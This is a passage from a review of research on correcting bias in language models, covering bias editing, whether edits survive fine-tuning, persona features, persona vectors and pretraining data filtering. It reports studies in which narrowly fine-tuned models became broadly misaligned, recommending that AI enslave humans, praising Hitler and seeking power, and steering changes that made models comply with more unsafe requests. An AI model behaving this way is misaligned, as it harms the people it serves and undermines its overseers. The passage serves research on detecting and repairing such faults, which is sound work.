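A better test of transfer replaced the key words with synonyms. Across four models and three kinds of bias, the score moved closer to 50% in eight of twelve cases, further away in three and stayed the same in one. Mistral's gender score worsened most, from 48.2% to 58.2%. Several scores on the synonym test were already near 50% before the edit, so there was little bias to correct.

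### Locating a layer and training it

In *LFTF* (short for "locating first and then fine-tuning"), Qin, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied how models associate gender with professions. They gave models openings such as "The lifeguard laughed because" and measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.

They first tried four standard fact-editing tools on Llama 3.2 3B. All four made the bias far worse, widening the average gap from 0.26 to at least 0.90. After "The nurse smiled because", the original model gave "she" a probability of 53% and "he" 2%, while an edited version gave "he" 100%. These tools replace one answer with another, so they replaced the stereotype with the opposite bias. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a training method that makes a model forget stereotyped examples while retaining their opposites.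 To keep the bias from reversing, it also uses an adversarial set of examples to forget and swaps datasets during training.

LFTF instead looks for the layer most involved and trains only that one. For each layer it computes

1 − cos(h_in, h_out)

where h_in and h_out are the activations entering and leaving the layer. The last layer of Qwen2.5-7B had the highest total over the training prompts. This score is a doubtful guide to bias, because it measures how much a layer changes the activations for any reason. The last layer might score highest on sentences about bridges too. A stronger test would alter one layer at a time and see which change closes the gap between "he" and "she".

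The training works, whatever the merits of the search. Qin and colleagues compared it with a prompt asking for unbiased answers and with training all of the model's weights on the same loss. They also measured whether the model follows a hint, such as "his" earlier in the sentence, by the average lead of the right pronoun, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B | Average gap | Follows a hint | MMLU accuracy |
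|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.532 | 72.4% |
| Prompt | 0.169 | 0.583 | 72.4% |
| LFTF, last layer only | 0.096 | 0.670 | 71.4% |
| All weights | 0.013 | 0.007 | 73.0% |

Training all the weights removed nearly the whole gap, but the model then stopped using the hints and treated "he" and "she" as equally likely even when the sentence made the gender clear. Training one layer left more bias, but the model still used the hints. This advantage held only partly for Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B, which used hints less well after LFTF than before.

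LFTF also reduced Qwen's accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems from 50.2% to 36.9%, which Qin and colleagues call a slight decline. MMLU accuracy fell by only one point, so a developer who checked nothing else would have missed the drop in maths accuracy.

In one of their examples, training had a second side effect, which was to nearly eliminate continuations other than "he" and "she". Before training, Llama 3 8B followed an opening about a nurse with "he" 4.8% of the time and "she" 50.2%, leaving 45% for other words. Afterwards the figures were 50.1% and 49.8%, leaving about 0.1% for all other continuations, including "they". This counts as a success because the score measures only the gap between "he" and "she".

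### How far a correction reaches

Changing more weights doesn't guarantee that a correction will apply in more situations. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings they had given its standard English version. This reduced the bias on several traits when the models rated one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they saw both versions side by side, as in a ranking. The citizens' assembly training also changed many answers at once, but the test questions closely resembled the training ones.

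In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models a procedure instead of a set of answers. Their 500 debiasing examples work through steps such as recognising a stereotype, asking why it may be wrong and replacing it. Fine-tuning alone on these examples brought modest gains. Having the model revise its own answer by the same steps brought larger ones, and combining the two gave the most reliable results. When the examples covered only gender, bias on other dimensions still fell, by up to 14.8%. This is better evidence that the effect generalises than another gender test would be, though Raj and colleagues acknowledge that the models may just have become better at producing answers that score well.

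They also compared their approach with eleven others. On Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B, BiasEdit reached low bias only with much lower accuracy on reasoning tests. This suggests that the damage seen in Llama 3 8B was not limited to one small model.

An edit aimed at one bias can also affect the model in other ways. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four correction methods on ten models. BiasEdit changes a model's weights, and the other three methods don't. Each time, they targeted one kind of bias (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured all four. The corrections sometimes reduced the targeted bias, but they frequently increased another or made the model less coherent. They applied BiasEdit to the second-to-last layer of every model, so it might do better with a layer chosen for each model.

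StereoSet, the benchmark they used, combines coherence and bias into one score by multiplying the "sensible" percentage by min(S, 100 − S) / 50, where S is the stereotype preference. By that formula, BiasEdit's gender score for Llama 3 8B would rise from 53 to 81, even though the model became much worse at rejecting nonsense. Developers therefore need to see the coherence and bias scores separately.

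### Whether edits survive later training

Companies often fine-tune a model again for their own purposes, so a correction may have to survive training that has nothing to do with bias. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested this for factual edits in 254 configurations. They changed facts such as a person's native language, fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated questions and checked which edits still worked.

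Most sets of edits became less reliable after fine-tuning, but by very different amounts. When 1,000 edits were made to Llama 2 with a method called AlphaEdit, their success rate fell from 93% to 50% after fine-tuning that trained only a small add-on. When 1,000 edits were made to GPT-J with another method, MEMIT, their success rate stayed at about 99% even after fine-tuning all the weights. Edits involving rare words tended to disappear more easily. Losing an edit didn't always restore the original answer. One model answered "Paris" originally, "Philadelphia" after the edit, and "London" after fine-tuning.

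Freezing the edited layers during fine-tuning did not protect the edits. In one comparison with 1,000 edits, Cheng and colleagues found that success fell from 100% to 60% when they trained only the other layers, and to 91% when they trained every layer. They attribute the larger drop to training fewer layers, which forces larger changes in each one and disrupts edits that depend on the combined effect of several layers. They also found that fine-tuning shifts the activations much further than an edit does, and in a nearly unrelated direction.

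What a model learned in pretraining seems to survive later fine-tuning better than edits do. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that editing GPT-2 XL reduced the share of original facts it retained to about 80%. Four kinds of later fine-tuning left this share almost unchanged, but the edited facts held up less well. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* similarly concludes that pretraining entrenches stereotypes and that they persist through fine-tuning. If both results hold for the Harnwick case, an employer's later training could wear away the correction and leave the original association between the town and docility in place.

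This evidence is indirect, because the tests of whether edits last used edits to facts, mostly in old models. An edit that balances two sentences might be more or less durable than one that replaces a name. Broad fine-tuning isn't permanent either. Yang and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues showing that further fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

Later training can also introduce bias. *RobustDebias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often amplified social biases in BERT, an older type of model. Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also make a chatbot broadly harmful. A developer who has corrected a model's treatment of Harnwick's applicants therefore needs to repeat the paired applications after every later round of training, even rounds unrelated to hiring.

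## Tracing judgements to training data and changing the data

Later training can weaken a correction, and it can also create faults that don't appear in its data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. It recommended that AI enslave humans and, according to Fortune (2025), called Adolf Hitler a "misunderstood genius". Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The insecure code can't have taught the model to admire Hitler, so the praise most likely came from pretraining.

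### The toxic persona feature

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect also occurs with training data other than code. They had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, so skimming a dataset could miss the more harmful answers.

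The team used a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many features) to compare the model's features before and after fine-tuning.

1. Run both versions on 44 test prompts and record the average strength of each of 2.1 million features.
2. Rank the features by how much they rose, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these in turn, and keep the ten that most strongly control misalignment.
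4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly.

The team named the most powerful of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. In web text, it responded most to quotations from morally dubious characters. The top passages include wartime airmen joking about the buildings they had fired on, and a news report about an award for sexist remarks. In chat logs, it responded to passages users had labelled offensive and to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. It responded most to jailbreaks that asked the model to play an unscrupulous character. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice.

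Steering the original GPT-4o by adding the toxic persona direction made it answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting the direction from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature is therefore one of the causes of the behaviour, not just a sign of it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice, and found several that represent helpful assistant characters and promote good behaviour.

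Wang and colleagues explain this by the characters in a model's pretraining data. Representing a character who gives bad advice makes bad answers easier to predict, so fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens that character, including its other habits. In a test that supports this explanation well, steering the original model towards the toxic persona lowered its prediction error on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost all the good ones. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits, taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B, could still steer the finished chat model.

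### A warning at 5% and a repair with 120 examples

Fine-tuning data is rarely all bad, so the OpenAI team also tested mixtures of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when the behavioural test score was still zero. A developer who monitors the feature could therefore detect the problem earlier than by reading the model's answers.

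After further fine-tuning on just 120 examples of secure code, the model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, or one ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. But on a broader set of tests, some harmful behaviours had not returned to normal after 180 training steps, and the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Good examples from another field seem to stop the misalignment from spreading beyond code without removing the model's tendency to write insecure code.

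Wang and colleagues say that their result applies only to this kind of misalignment. One brief fine-tuning run had strengthened the villain persona, and another weakened it. There is little reason to expect that a prejudice a model learned from millions of web pages would be as easy to remove.

### One million web documents

Data attribution is the attempt to find the training data behind a behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried it on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of its answers misaligned. They then looked for features that were stronger in this model than in one fine-tuned on good advice from the same field. This is better than comparing the model before and after fine-tuning,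 because changes caused by the subject alone cancel out.

Of the 126 features selected for steering, 25 could make a well-behaved model misaligned. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, responds to attempts to put a chatbot into an "evil" mode. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% after bad fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

Steering could also return misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment. Subtracting one feature from Gemma 2 9B cut its rate to about 1%, and strengthening a feature for polite uncertainty cut the rate of the medical version from 27.5% to 1.25%. But the features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably repair it, so a feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily the one that caused it in a given model.

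Next, the team ran a million web documents, spread evenly over 24 topics, through the models and ranked the documents by the average strength of each harmful feature. The top documents included fan-site descriptions of villains, stories of domination and coercive control, and angry blog posts about politics. For sarcasm features, the top documents contained mockery on almost any subject.

These documents show what a feature responds to, but not what created it. The companies haven't disclosed their pretraining data, so the team used an open collection of similar web pages. To test whether the documents could cause misalignment, the team fine-tuned models on them.

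- Human-written documents, lightly cleaned and paired with prompts, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and the model that reached this figure was incoherent 32% of the time.
- When GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, with incoherence just under 10%.
- Questions and answers inspired by random documents took Gemma 3 to only 4.0% at the same training settings.

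The villainous content therefore matters, but a chat model seems to learn it only when it is written as a chatbot's answer or in a model's phrasing. The experiment doesn't show which of the two is responsible. It also provides little evidence about pretraining, where models routinely learn from raw documents. Vetter and colleagues note that the direct test would be to pretrain with and without the documents, which they could not afford.

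Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, how much a training passage contributed to a bad output. They compare the change in weights that would make the passage more likely with the change that would make the output more likely. If the two changes point the same way, the passage probably contributed to the output. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses these estimates to guide detoxification and compares the method with filtering by word list and by classifier.

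### Contempt for groups or general villainy

The toxic persona includes contempt for groups of people. When the OpenAI team steered GPT-4o towards it, the model produced text wishing for the enslavement of more Native Americans and describing women and children as possessions. One of the chat passages that most strongly activated the toxic persona feature describes a shop turning a man away because he is homeless. The strongest feature that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2 concerns rules about how each gender should behave.

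Most of the steered models' behaviour is broader than denying the standing of a particular group. Their responses also include power-seeking, plans for crimes and reckless advice. A response advocating that AI enslave humanity denies everyone's standing.

The tests can't separate dehumanising judgements from harmful values. OpenAI's grading instructions list several signs of "evil", including explicitly racist or sexist statements, theft, murder and a wish for harmful control, and the grader gives one mark for all of them. Health is the largest category of test prompts, at 23%, and only 7% of prompts ask for opinions about humans. We therefore can't tell from a misalignment rate of 62% how many answers demeaned a group, and a rate of 0% doesn't rule out a harmful value. The grader would treat the remark that a Harnwick applicant "may need close supervision" as harmless.

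Paired job applications, differing only in the applicant's school, would be a more informative test. If steering away from the toxic persona narrowed the score gap between applicants from Harnwick's school and others, that would indicate that the feature contributes to the judgement about the town. If every applicant's score rose by the same amount, that would indicate that the feature represents hostility to applicants in general. Neither team ran such a test.

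### Persona vectors

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and its features may not include the trait a developer cares about. In 2025 Chen and colleagues proposed the persona vector, which takes less compute to find and is built from a description of the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) explain in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that the model answers questions under two sets of instructions, one to show the trait and the other to avoid it. The vector v is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two sets of answers at one layer.

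Chen and colleagues proposed using the vector to flag training examples. Suppose a prompt x has the answer y in the training data, while the model's own answer would be y′. The score is

(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)) · v / |v|

where h is the average activation over the answer. If the training answer lies at 9 along a contempt vector and the model's own answer at 3, the score is 6, and training on the example would probably pull the model towards contempt. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because a question about a massacre may raise the reading however decent the reply is. A developer can then delete, rewrite or read the examples with the highest scores.

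Screening training examples one by one can miss examples that are harmless individually but together teach a model harmful behaviour. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), every training example was appropriate in its original context, so a reviewer checking only whether each one was acceptable would have removed none of them. Fine-tuning on these examples still raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%, depending on the model. The models had applied a behaviour from one context in another where it was wrong.

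The vector can also be used for preventative steering. During fine-tuning, the developer adds it to the activations at one layer, then removes it after training. The vector pushes the model towards malice during training, so the weights need to change less to fit malicious data.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with an "evil" vector. After training on intensely malicious answers, the model scored 92 out of 100 for evil without steering and 33 with it. On milder data, the scores were 34 and 1. A random vector of the same length barely helped. The team measured the training signal and found that malicious text normally pushes the activations further along v, and that adding the vector reverses this push. The steered model may overshoot the malice in the text, so that training pulls it back, but this can't be the whole explanation because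 some of the protection remained when the team removed this part of the signal.

The method also hinders harmless learning. When the malicious training answers were all in capital letters, an unsteered model went on to write 99% of its text in capitals, compared with 51% for the steered model. Stronger steering prevented nearly all the malice but also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

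Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that preventative steering can also change which requests a model refuses. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) or hallucination (making things up). In Qwen2.5 14B, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of attacks on one safety benchmark from 91% to 6%, though hallucination fell only to 70%. Steering against sycophancy raised the same model's compliance with unsafe requests on another benchmark from 42% to 59%. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both changes. Each figure comes from a single run.

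Contempt for a group would be hard to capture as a trait. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the malicious examples. They had to use a vector from a fine-tuned version instead. Their inventory of 53 traits, the broadest so far, includes impoliteness and anger but not contempt for any group.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that deleting contemptuous text before pretraining, to keep a model from learning contempt, can backfire. A model trained on little toxic text may have no separate direction for toxicity, so steering it away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts. In a toy network storing twelve patterns in four dimensions, making a rare pattern more common in the training data reduced the overlap between its direction and the others.

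They then pretrained Olmo-1B, a model with a billion weights, on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data, and the amount of clean text stayed the same. They trained two models on each mixture, steered 30 attention heads away from toxicity, and used Perspective to score the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts, many of which were hostile to one of 13 demographic groups. Perplexity, calculated here from the published losses, measures the damage to the models' predictions of ordinary text.

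| Pretraining data | Steering | Toxicity, 0 to 100 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 13.7 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 14.2 |
| 10% from 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 17.3 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 25.3 |

Training on 4chan text made the model more toxic without steering but much less toxic with it. The fairest comparison is at similar perplexity, where medium steering of the 4chan model left a toxicity of 8.2, against 19.8 for strong steering of the clean model. The headline figure of 2.6 is less attractive because perplexity nearly doubled. DPO also worked better on the model trained with 10% 4chan text, reducing toxicity to 27.5 instead of 38.9, while ordinary fine-tuning gained less than two points. Beyond 10%, the benefit for the steered model began to shrink.

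The model tested had a billion weights and was trained on some 20 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards, and the best proportion of 4chan data may be quite different in a large model. Ordinary web text may already contain enough abuse to give a large model a clear direction for it. Perspective measured only toxicity, and 4chan's abuse is mostly blatant, so the result may not extend to polite disparagement. The benefit also depends on applying the correction, because without it the model is more toxic than one trained on clean data.

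### The case for removal

The main argument for cleaning the data is that corrections applied after pretraining can't completely suppress what a model has learned. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) makes this argument, which fits the finding that DPO leaves toxic value vectors almost unchanged. Its method uses a language model to find the toxic parts of each text and rewrite them while keeping the meaning. With the rewritten data, the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL, a very old model, fell from 0.42 to 0.18.

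Filtering also doesn't necessarily make a model impossible to correct. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining data as a test case, deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. For their largest models, this slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would. The models could still learn to behave well when asked about medicine. This weakens the claim that a model must know a subject to learn good conduct in it, but contempt is very different from medicine, so the result may not apply there.

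*Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests why the evidence seems to conflict. Filtering out text related to biological threats gave lasting protection, probably because precise technical facts come from a small share of documents. Filtering for toxicity has not worked as well, and toxicity doesn't depend on such facts. By this reasoning, a stereotype about a small town, which may come from a few forum threads, might be easier to filter out than contempt for women, which appears all over the web. Nobody seems to have tested this.

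Careful pretraining doesn't protect a model from bad fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one with filtered data and one with extra examples of well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on bad advice.

### Who disappears from the data

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. They matched the names to Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender and origin. The origin category "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western countries.

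| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
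| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters, which look for harmful text, removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men within each origin group, apart from one tie. Much of this difference comes from filtering sexual content. The most common occupation among Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common before filtering. Other removals were mistakes, such as those triggered by "married to", one of the five most frequent matches for the Hatebase list.

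The last two filters select for quality, and they removed more text about men. They are poor safety filters, since the Wikipedia version kept about nine-tenths of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

The harm filters have little effect on the overall balance. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before any filtering. The published figures imply that the Shutterstock list would lower this to 21.2% and the Reddit filter would raise it to 24.7%. The imbalance on the web is far larger than any the filters add. However, some losses are concentrated in ways the average doesn't show, such as those of Central Americans in the later audit by Stranisci and colleagues, who point out that guard models then suppress mentions of the same groups a second time, when the model is in use. Because the 2025 study counts only people with a Wikipedia page, it also can't measure the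 effect on sentences about groups or private individuals.

Rewriting training data can remove abuse while keeping mentions of the people abused. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite pairs of posts from 100,000 discussions on 4chan's politics board, aiming to remove the insults and keep any useful facts. But the rewriter may also keep the judgement. If it turns "Harnwick people are sheep" into "Harnwick people tend to follow others", the new sentence will pass a toxicity filter but still teach a model trained on it that the town's people are docile.
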